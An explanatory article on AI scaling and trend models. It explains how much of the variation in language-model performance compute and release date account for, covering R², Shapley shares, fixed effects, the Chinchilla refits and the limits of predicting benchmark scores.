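# How much of the variation in AI capability scaling and trend models explain

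## What scaling and trend models fit, and what they leave over

A scaling model is a fitted equation that predicts how well an AI system performs from its size, the amount of data it was trained on, and the amount of computation used to train it. A trend model predicts performance from the release date alone. Researchers have fitted both mostly to large language models, which learn by predicting text. They use them to decide how large a system to train and to guess what later systems will be able to do.

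How much these fits explain depends on the question. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 language models and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier (the best models of their time) to training compute. Yet across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the differences in performance, and their regression leaves 47% unexplained. These results can both hold because the frontier figure describes what contributes to a few top scores, while the other two describe why scores differ across a large and varied set of models.

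An invented example shows how the gap arises. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 points on some capability scale, and two models with equal compute typically differ by 1 point. If one model had 5,000 times as much compute as another, the difference is 3.7 tenfold steps, worth about 3 points, and the 1 point of scatter matters little by comparison. Among a few hundred models whose compute all lies within a factor of ten, the slope is the same, but compute can separate them by at most 0.8 points, so most of the scatter comes from something else.

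### What the fits try to explain

Capability has no natural unit, so every fit uses a proxy for it. The oldest proxy is loss. A language model reads text in tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better. A loss of 2 nats means the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 13.5%, since $e^{-2} = 0.135$. Loss changes smoothly and is close to what training minimises, but a drop of 0.1 nats is hard to translate into anything a user would notice.

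A benchmark score is easier to interpret because it is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. Guessing gets 25% on a test with four options per question, so researchers often rescale scores to put guessing at zero. A single benchmark can track progress over only a short range, because early models all score near the bottom of the scale and later ones all score near the top.

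Combined indices try to get round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\text{slope} \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})\big)$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Neither compute nor date enters the calculation, so a relation with either that turns up later is not there by construction. The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same method in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The zero and the unit are arbitrary; *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives the index's anchors as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

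Summarising an AI model's capability in one number loses information before any scaling or trend model is fitted. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their capability value predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. An index omits that kind of specialisation, so a scaling or trend model that fits the index well can still fit a particular skill poorly.

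The remaining stand-in is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time skilled humans take to complete tasks that a system completes with 50% success.

### What does the explaining

On the other side of the equation stand the number of parameters (N, the adjustable values inside the model), the number of training tokens (D), training compute (C) and the release date. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. Few developers publish it, but N and D give a fair approximation:

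$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 comes from a count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running one token through a model with N parameters takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice that, another 4N. Total training compute is therefore about 6N times the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

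The 6ND approximation leaves out some operations and covers only training, so it excludes the extra compute a model uses when it reasons at length before answering.

Release date is a proxy for everything that changed over time, including compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A trend model therefore captures much of the effect of compute that a scaling model does, along with the effects of better methods, better data and other improvements.

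### The equations for loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of data and found that loss followed power laws. With plenty of data, it depended on the number of parameters as

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N_c$ is a constant that sets the scale, and the exponent $\alpha_N$ gives the rate of improvement. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. Loss also follows power laws in data and compute, with exponents of about 0.095 and 0.050, so ten times the compute, allocated optimally, cuts the loss by about 11%. Taking logarithms of both sides turns a power law into a straight line, which is why nearly all later work plots capability against the logarithm of compute.

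A pure power law heads towards zero loss, and real text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues noted themselves that the curve had to flatten at some point. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the floor into the equation and fitted it to over 400 training runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

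$E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the added loss from having only $N$ parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the added loss from training on only $D$ tokens. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the published constants fit them poorly, because the fitting procedure had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded the results. Their own values are $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The table applies the equation with these values to Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher is the earlier and larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the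 same compute budget, so 6ND differs slightly between the two only because it is approximate.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The refit puts Chinchilla ahead of Gopher, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a large range of tests. An equation with compute as its only input would give the two models nearly the same prediction and fail to explain the difference, even though it is known to come from how the developer divided the budget between model size and data. Two fits can also nearly agree on the total loss but disagree about its sources. The original constants, unrounded, give Chinchilla a loss of 1.92, within 3% of the refit's figure, but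 a data penalty of 0.14, almost twice the refit's.

### From loss to log-odds

Benchmark scores cannot follow a straight line for long, since they stop at 0% and 100%. The usual remedy is to convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. For a score of 84.6%, the ratio is 84.6 / 15.4 = 5.49, and its natural logarithm is 1.70. A score of 50% becomes 0, and a score of 30.2% becomes −0.84. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and a straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in percentages.

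Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, set out the step from one form to the other. The older laws relate the logarithm of a model's error to the logarithm of its compute; for errors that run from 0 to 1, the log-odds take the place of the logarithm. For a score $y$, the simplest scaling model is then

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = a + b \log_{10} C + \text{residual}$$

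where $a$ fixes the height of the line and $b$ is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute. The simplest trend model has the same build:

$$\log(\text{capability}) = a + b \times \text{date} + \text{residual}$$

Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of time horizon against date, so a constant slope means a constant doubling time. An index such as Epoch's doesn't need the logarithm, because it already rises roughly in a straight line with date.

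The residual is the model's observed value minus the value on the line. If the line predicts 40% and the model scores 50%, the residual is 0 − (−0.41), or +0.41 log-odds. If the line predicts 80% and the model scores 90%, the same ten-point difference is +0.81 log-odds. The choice of scale therefore affects which misses count as large and how much of the variation a fit seems to explain.

The residual also depends on whether the analyst fits one line to all models or a separate line to each model family. Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate line to each family, such as the Llama 2 models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and compute then accounted for over 90% of the variation in their main capability measure. The fit is close partly because a family often has only three to five models, and a line can easily pass close to so few points. But models in a family also share a training recipe,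 so the family's $a$ and $b$ capture the quality of that recipe. When all families share one line, differences in recipe quality become part of the residual.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer can attain with a given compute budget, rather than the typical score. It fits a curve that 98% of models with the same compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 54% on MATH Level 5, a hard mathematics benchmark. A model's distance below the curve measures how far it falls short of good practice. Scores still vary widely among models with similar compute, and a stable upper edge does not explain that variation.

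### Three questions and a causal one

R² is the usual measure of how much of the difference among models a fit accounts for. It is the share of the variance in a particular sample, on a particular scale, that the fit reproduces. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), release date accounts for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, across some twenty models. A model that scores higher than its release date predicts on one benchmark tends to do so on the others as well, so the date trend misses something general about the models.

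Another question is how much of a rise over time to attribute to a given factor. Answering it means taking two points, such as the best models of 2023 and 2025, and dividing the gap between them among compute, better methods and other factors. The spread of all the other models matters only to the extent that it helped set the slope. The contributions can have opposite signs, so one factor may contribute more than the whole rise. The 80–90% figure from Mertens and colleagues is closely related to this quantity, though strictly it divides up a top model's score at one date.

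Forecast error is measured in nats, percentage points or months, on models that were not used in the fit. A high R² does not guarantee a small forecast error. Kwa and colleagues' time horizons run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, nearly twelve doublings. If models were spread evenly across those doublings and typically missed the trend line by a factor of two, the line would still account for more than 90% of the variance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann equation describes its own data well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens between the runs used for the fit and the larger runs it has to predict. Assuming that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well is a common confusion in many disciplines, according to Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011).

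None of these numbers alone can establish whether compute *causes* the gains. Release date accounts for half or more of the variance on some benchmarks, though the passage of time does not itself make a model better. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) observes that later models are usually larger, so date and compute explain some of the same variance, and a regression has to split it between them. Developers who can pay for the largest runs may well also have better data and more experienced staff, which could improve their models too. Isolating the effect of compute requires changing it while holding the recipe fixed. Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues did that for loss, with models far smaller than today's largest.

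## How explained and unexplained shares are calculated

R² compares the scatter that a fit leaves behind with the scatter that was there to begin with. Someone who knows nothing about a model's compute or release date can do no better than guess the sample's average score. Squaring each model's distance from that average and adding up the squares gives the total variation. The same sum for distances from the fitted line gives the variation that the fit leaves over, and

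$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the average}}$$

The least-squares line is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For this line, R² also equals the variance of the fitted values divided by the variance of the observed values, and the squared correlation between fitted and observed values, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves.

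With one predictor, R² stays the same if the two variables swap places. A regression of compute on benchmark scores gives the same R² as a regression of scores on compute, though nobody thinks the scores explain the compute. Carnegie Mellon's *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (2015), a set of lecture notes, criticizes the phrase "fraction of variance explained" for this reason. The phrase is too well established to avoid, but it refers only to the quantity that the formula calculates.

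### Why one law can give many values of R²

For a straight-line scaling model with slope $b$ and residual standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula becomes

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2 \, \text{Var}(\log_{10} C)}{b^2 \, \text{Var}(\log_{10} C) + \sigma^2}$$

The slope and the residual describe how scores depend on compute. The variance of $\log_{10} C$ describes which models the analyst happened to collect.

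Suppose that ten times the compute adds 0.79 log-odds, the slope Mertens and colleagues estimate, and that the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5. In a sample where $\log_{10} C$ has a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical model's compute is a factor of ten from the middle, compute accounts for a variance of 0.62 and the residuals for 0.25. R² is then 0.62 / 0.87, or about 71%. In a sample where $\log_{10} C$ has a standard deviation of 0.3, or a factor of two, compute accounts for a variance of only 0.056, and R² falls to about 18% even though compute has the same effect in both samples.

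In *The coefficient of determination exposed!* (1973), Hahn demonstrated the effect with simulated data. He drew points around the line Y = 5 + X with random errors of standard deviation 1. With X running from 10 to 20, R² was 0.89. When he kept only the 30 points with X between 14 and 16, it fell to 0.21. The expected values were 0.91 and 0.40, so part of the drop was due to chance.

The residual standard deviation matters more than R² for predicting a single model's score. If the line predicts a score of 50%, which is 0 log-odds, one standard deviation either way covers −0.5 to +0.5 log-odds, or about 38% to 62%. If the residuals are normally distributed, roughly two-thirds of models should score in that range, and 95% should score between about 27% and 73%. These ranges are the same in the sample with an R² of 71% and the one with an R² of 18%. In practice they would be somewhat wider,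 because the line itself is an estimate. Hahn recommended the standard deviation around the line over R² as a single measure of how well a regression predicts, because it is in the units of the outcome.

A high R² doesn't show that the fitted line has the right shape. In an example from the Carnegie Mellon notes, a straight line has an R² of 0.745 even though the 200 simulated points follow a curve that first falls and then rises steeply. Small samples, such as model families with three to five members, can also produce high values by chance. According to Hahn's table, the R² for two unrelated variables has a one-in-ten chance of reaching 0.976 with three observations, 0.65 with five and 0.30 with ten.

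### Dividing R² among overlapping factors

When two predictors are uncorrelated, each has its own share of R² and the shares add up. Compute and release date are correlated, so the amount each adds to R² depends on which goes into the regression first. In an invented example, compute alone gives an R² of 0.50, date alone gives 0.40, and the two together give 0.55.

| Order of entry | Added by compute | Added by date |
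|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Date first | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.225 |

The Shapley decomposition uses the averages in the last row as the explained shares. They add up to 0.55, which leaves a residual of 0.45. The same shares follow from the overlap between the two variables: only compute explains 0.15, only date explains 0.05, and either can explain the other 0.35. The method divides that 0.35 equally between compute and date.

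The name comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed to credit each player in a team with the average of what that player adds over every order of joining. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) recounts that Lindeman, Merenda and Gold arrived at the same rule for regression in 1980 without using game theory. Statisticians often call it LMG after them. For $p$ factors, the rule requires the R² of $2^p$ regressions, one for each combination of factors, so three factors require eight regressions. No share is negative, because adding a predictor can't lower R² in the sample used for the fit.

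Halving the overlap is a convention. Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) compares it with a rule by Feldman that also averages over orders but weights them unequally. With two predictors, the weight of an order is proportional to what its first predictor adds when entered last. In the example, compute adds 0.15 and date adds 0.05 when entered last, so the order with compute first gets a weight of three quarters. Compute then receives 0.41 and date 0.14, compared with 0.325 and 0.225 under the Shapley rule. Both sets add up to 0.55, and the data can't be used to determine which is right.

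The Shapley rule can also assign a share to a factor with no effect of its own. Suppose scores depend only on compute, with an R² of 0.50, and date has a correlation of 0.8 with compute. A regression on date alone then has an R² of 0.50 × 0.8², or 0.32, though date adds nothing once compute is included. Date's Shapley share is half of 0.32, or 0.16, and compute's is 0.34. Under Feldman's rule, date's share would be zero.

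Grömping argues that a share of zero isn't always the better answer. If the passage of time leads developers to buy more compute, and compute raises scores, then time contributes through compute. A factor that is only correlated with compute and influences nothing deserves no share. Both situations can produce the same coefficients and the same R², so the equal split is a compromise for when we don't know which one holds. As two predictors approach perfect correlation, the rule gives them equal shares, according to *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022). An even split between compute and date could therefore mean that they matter equally, or only that their effects can't be separated in the sample.

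Shapley shares are also estimates from a sample, so a different set of models would give somewhat different shares. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) provides a way to calculate their margins of error.

### Fixed effects and compute factors

A developer's identity isn't a quantity, so it can't enter a regression the way compute does. A fixed effect solves this by giving each group its own constant, which the regression adds to the prediction for every model in that group. Mertens and colleagues use one set of constants for release periods and another for developers:

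$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = a + b \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \text{residual}$$

One group in each set has to be the baseline, with an effect of zero, because otherwise all the constants could shift together without changing any prediction. The sign of an effect therefore depends on the baseline. DeepSeek's effect is +0.28 when small developers are the baseline, but −1.16 in a separate regression on major developers only, where Nvidia is the baseline. The two results nearly agree, since Nvidia's effect in the first regression is +1.41, which puts DeepSeek 1.13 below Nvidia.

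Variance that a fixed effect absorbs counts as explained, even though the effect doesn't identify what the group's models have in common. It could be better data, or training on material that resembles the test. If a developer has only one model in the sample, the developer's fixed effect fits that model exactly and leaves a residual of zero.

Adjusted R² makes a partial correction by charging for each fitted term. Cornell and Berger (1987), in *Factors that Influence the Value of the Coefficient of Determination*, give it as

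$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n - 1}{n - p - 1}$$

for $n$ observations and $p$ terms besides the constant. One of the regressions by Mertens and colleagues covers 61 smaller models from major developers and has nine such terms. Its R² of 0.68 becomes 0.63. For their full sample of 809 models the correction is less than 0.01.

An effect in log-odds is hard to picture, so they convert it into a compute factor $M$, the multiple of training compute that would change the score by the same amount. For an effect $\delta$, this means solving

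$$b \log_{10}(M C) = b \log_{10} C + \delta$$

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so $b \log_{10} C$ cancels, leaving $b \log_{10} M = \delta$ and

$$M = 10^{\delta / b}$$

With a slope of 0.79, an effect of 0.69 log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5, and a residual of 0.5 is equivalent to multiplying it by 4.3. The 0.5 in the earlier example comes from applying this conversion in reverse. Mertens and colleagues report a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles among ten main developers. That gap equals 0.79 × log₁₀ 41, or 1.27 log-odds. In a normal distribution, those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is about 0.5.

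The slope is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in it cause large errors in the compute factor $M$. The estimated slope is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. An effect of 1.4 log-odds gives a factor of 59 at that slope, but 215 if the slope is one standard error lower (0.60) and 27 if it is one standard error higher (0.98). These figures only illustrate the sensitivity, because a refit with another slope would also change the effect. A large compute factor can come from a shallow slope as well as from a large effect.

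The formula also assumes that the lines for different groups are parallel. If they aren't, the factor depends on the score at which the analyst compares them. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a curved model to image classifiers and estimated that better methods halved the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy every 7.7 months, and the compute needed to reach 88% every 0.7 months.

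### Splitting a rise between two models

The fixed-effects equation holds exactly for every model in the sample, because the residual makes up any difference. Subtracting the equation for an earlier model from the equation for a later one therefore divides the rise between them without remainder:

$$\Delta(\text{log-odds}) = b\,\Delta \log_{10} C + \Delta\delta + \Delta\nu + \Delta(\text{residual})$$

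Mertens and colleagues apply this to Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Estimated training compute is $10^{23.9}$ FLOP for Llama 2 70B and $10^{27.6}$ FLOP for GPT-4.5, a difference of 3.7 orders of magnitude.

| Component | Change in log-odds | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | 116% |
| Release period | +0.7 | 28% |
| Developer | +0.3 | 12% |
| Residual | −1.3 | −52% |
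| Total | +2.5 | 100% |

(The components add up to 2.6 because of rounding.) Compute's share is above 100% because the residual fell. GPT-4.5 did worse against the prediction for its compute, period and developer than Llama 2 did against its own. If the residuals had been equal, the score would have risen by about 3.8 log-odds. The 116% is the compute term divided by the actual rise, so the other contributions can also be large.

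Subtracting one model's score from another's also cancels the unit of compute, an arbitrary choice that affects how any single score is divided into shares. Counting compute in units of $10^{15}$ FLOP instead of single FLOP makes the term $b \log_{10} C$ smaller by 0.79 × 15, or about 12 log-odds, and the constant $a$ grows to compensate. The predictions stay the same, but the compute term's share of the score changes. The 80–90% that Mertens and colleagues give for compute at the frontier is such a share, so it depends on where they set the zero of the log-compute scale.

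Each component contributes the same amount in any order only because the model is a sum in log-odds. In percentage points, the order matters. Suppose a model starts at −1 log-odds, or 27%, and compute adds 2 and better methods add 1, taking it to 88%. If compute is added first, it contributes 46 points and methods contribute 15. If methods are added first, they contribute 23 points and compute contributes 38.

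Erdil and Besiroglu dealt with this problem in their study of 124 image classifiers by averaging over all six orderings of compute, data and methods. Their shares depend far more on the choice of endpoints than on the choice of scale. Methods account for 71% of the gain between AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, and ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the gain between ResNeXt-101 and the later BiT-L. Calculating the second share in log-odds gives 24% instead of 25%. They divide up only the rise that their fitted model predicts and leave out the residual, so a fall like the one from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 couldn't show up in their shares.

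### Ceilings on R²

No fit can be expected to explain all the variance, partly because test scores include chance. A model with a true success rate of 50% will usually not answer exactly half of a given set of questions correctly. If each answer is an independent draw, the standard deviation of this noise in log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{n p (1-p)}$ for $n$ questions and a success rate $p$. At a 50% success rate, this is 0.14 for 200 questions and 0.37 for 30.

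In psychology, a test's reliability is the share of score variance that reflects real differences among test takers. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) shows that reliability can be written as an R². It is therefore a ceiling on the R² of any prediction of the scores, because even a perfect measure of a model's ability couldn't predict the noise. In the narrow sample above, where R² was 18%, the total variance was 0.31. If scores cluster around 50%, the ceiling for that sample is about 93% with a 200-question test and about 56% with a 30-question test.

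Errors in the compute figures also lower R². If random error makes up a tenth of the variance in recorded $\log_{10} C$, an R² that would have been 71% falls to 64%. Such errors are most likely for large proprietary models, and Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for 16 models.

Models that share a base can lower the ceiling on the explained share. A base is an existing model that developers fine-tune, or train a little further for some purpose. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 models on their main leaderboard to 211 bases and gave fine-tuned models the training-token count of their base. All versions of one base therefore have practically the same recorded compute, whatever their scores.

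Suppose that 30% of the variance in scores is among models that share a base model. Any function of pretraining compute has to predict the same score for all models with the same base, so that 30% stays in the residual and R² can't exceed 70%. A fit with an R² of 50% then explains five-sevenths of the variance that pretraining compute could explain. Release date and fine-tuning developer can differ among models with the same base, so a regression that includes them can have an R² above 70%.

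Cornell and Berger call variation among repeated observations at one value of the predictor "pure error". In one of their examples, five single observations give an R² of 0.926, while three observations at each of the same five points, with the same fitted line and residual variance, give 0.896. The scatter among repeats gives an estimate of the noise that doesn't depend on the line, so residuals much larger than that scatter suggest that the line has the wrong shape. This test is less clear-cut for AI models because base models also differ in data and training methods.

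### Scale, sample and weighting

According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, R² values are comparable only between fits to the same data with the same outcome on the same scale. For example, if seven models released at equal intervals had time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 minutes, a straight-line fit over time would have an R² of 100% using the logarithms of the horizons but 77% using the horizons in minutes.

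The scale also determines which models affect the result most. If time horizons are measured in minutes, a prediction that is off by a factor of two adds much more error for long horizons than for short ones, while in logarithms it adds the same error at any length. When scores are rescaled for guessing and converted to log-odds, the gap between 1% and 2% is about as large as the gap between 50% and 67%. In a sample with many weak models, much of the log-odds variance can therefore come from differences that are mostly luck. Log-odds are undefined for a model that scores at or below the guessing rate, so the analyst has to drop the model or adjust its score.

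Formulas for R² that agree for straight-line fits give different values for curved ones. Cornell and Berger fitted a power law to seven points by taking logarithms, then calculated R² on the original scale in four ways and got values from 0.929 to 0.997. They recommend the formula at the start of this section, one minus the ratio of squared residuals to total variation.

A single AI model can change R² drastically if its compute is far from that of the other models. Cornell and Berger warn that adding one extreme point to a cluster of 5 to 20 observations can raise R² from below 0.2 to above 0.95. Adding one very large frontier model to a set of small ones could have that effect.

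Even with the range fixed, R² depends on how the models are spread within it. With the same slope of 0.79 and residual of 0.5, and compute covering three tenfold steps, Cornell and Berger's formulas give an R² of about 65% if the models are evenly spaced and about 85% if half are at each end. Weighting also changes the spread. If an analyst counts every model once, a base model with a hundred fine-tuned versions counts a hundred times. If the popular base models are all of similar size, most of the weight then falls on a narrow band of compute. Counting each base model once would spread the weight over a wider range and, with the same slope and residual, raise R².

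## Controlled training experiments

In a controlled training experiment, one team fixes the architecture, text corpus and training procedure, then trains many models that differ only in size or number of training tokens. The developer's resources and the release date are the same for every model, so their effects can't be mistaken for the effect of compute. The residual shrinks to errors in the shape of the fitted curve, imperfect training settings and small differences between runs that start from different random values. The team can also hold compute fixed, change the training recipe or the corpus, and attribute any difference in performance to that change.

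### Loss within one recipe

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 language models, using roughly 3 million Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. They kept to one architecture family and one main data mixture, and increased the number of parameters and tokens by a factor of √2 at each step. They measured loss in bits per character, which uses base-2 logarithms and averages over characters instead of tokens.

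Their runs expose a flaw in the Hoffmann equation. According to that equation, a model of size $N$ that trains on √2 times as much data improves by

$$L(N, D) - L(N, \sqrt{2}\,D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\left(1 - 2^{-\beta/2}\right)$$

The floor $E$ and the size penalty cancel, leaving no $N$ on the right-hand side, so under the Hoffmann equation 41% more data should help small and large models equally. But in the experiments, the improvement varied systematically with model size. The equation averages over this variation, so it fits best in the middle of the size range and worst at the ends, where extrapolation starts.

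Li and colleagues therefore let the data term depend on model size. Their law, which they call Farseer, has the form

$$L(N, D) = f(N) + g(N)\, D^{-h(N)}$$

where each of the three functions has three fitted constants. With their published values, the data exponent $h$ is about 0.31 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.19 for one with 10 billion. Nine constants will nearly always fit better than the Hoffmann equation's five on the data used for the fit, so the comparison that counts is on other runs. On six held-out runs with larger or off-grid combinations of size and data, Farseer's average error was 0.50% of the loss, compared with 2.68% for the Hoffmann equation. For the largest model, with 25.1 billion parameters, Li and colleagues were off by 0.47%.

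A 0.5% error in the total loss is a much larger share of the loss that scaling can reduce, because most of the total is the floor $E$. In the refitted Hoffmann equation, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, and only 0.156 of that is above the floor. An error of 0.5% in the total is about 6% of this reducible part, and a model that much worse than predicted would need about 1.4 times the compute to make up the difference. An error of 2.68% is a third of the reducible part and corresponds to about five times the compute.

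Farseer's accuracy also depends on how far it extrapolates. When the fit included only models up to 1.9 billion parameters, its error on 6.4-billion-parameter models was 0.6%. When the fit included models up to 5.4 billion, the error fell to 0.06%. The formula can't hold at every size. With the published constants, predicted loss approaches about 0.002 bits per character as the number of parameters grows without limit, which is too low to be possible for text that is partly unpredictable.

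### Good predictions from uncertain constants

The constants in these equations are much less certain than the curve they produce. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the constant $B$ is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. A larger $B$ with a larger $\beta$ gives nearly the same losses over the range of the data, so neither can be estimated precisely from these runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' 80% interval is about 50 times as wide. They calculate that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had between 400 and 500. The early stopping that distorted the original constants also caused the narrow range, because the fitting procedure stopped close to its starting values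 each time it ran on a resampled version of the data.

The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with their two other methods. Both sets of constants give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, so a fit can predict loss closely and still be wrong by a factor of 3.5 about the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

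Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original Chinchilla paper allows three readings of how many parameters each model had, with differences of up to 15.2%. All three readings support the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. The fitted exponents are more sensitive to the parameter counts. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters for every model, the fitted $\alpha$ ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the size of the smallest model but hardly affects the largest, so it changes the slope of the fitted line. Real studies differ in this way because some count the parameters that represent the vocabulary and others leave them out.

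Training settings are another source of error. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey that refits the same data under different choices of equation, learning rate and model range, found scaling laws hard to reproduce, especially from models with 100 million parameters or fewer. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this difficulty to hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They couldn't find a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they found a rough one with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256.

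Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9% of the settings tried on the 4-million-parameter models came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Much of the scatter in a small-scale study can therefore come from poor tuning, which would matter less at larger sizes. Even with good tuning, extrapolating far beyond the data is risky. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs. The laws agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because each sample gave a different estimate of the loss floor.

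### From loss to benchmark scores

The fit weakens when the outcome is a benchmark score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for language models of different sizes, trained on several corpora and tested on 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

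$$y = a\,e^{c x} + b$$

where $x$ measures how well the model predicts a validation text and $y$ is the task score. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this criterion. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly.

The 39% is a share of tasks, so it can't be compared with an R². It also depends on the criterion, which counts tasks with a sudden rise as failures. An S-shaped curve fits those tasks well once the rise is visible, but the rise is hard to predict from models that haven't reached it yet.

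Results also changed with the experimental setup. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' study and a second one. Scores on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. The trend on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, disappeared in the study whose models covered a narrower range of loss. A narrow range of compute also lowers R², so a missing trend doesn't always mean that scale has no effect. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods could make more tasks predictable.

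In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that one reason for the irregularity is how benchmarks are scored. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how strongly the score correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed answers, the figure fell to about 40%. It fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The other benchmarks had similar patterns.

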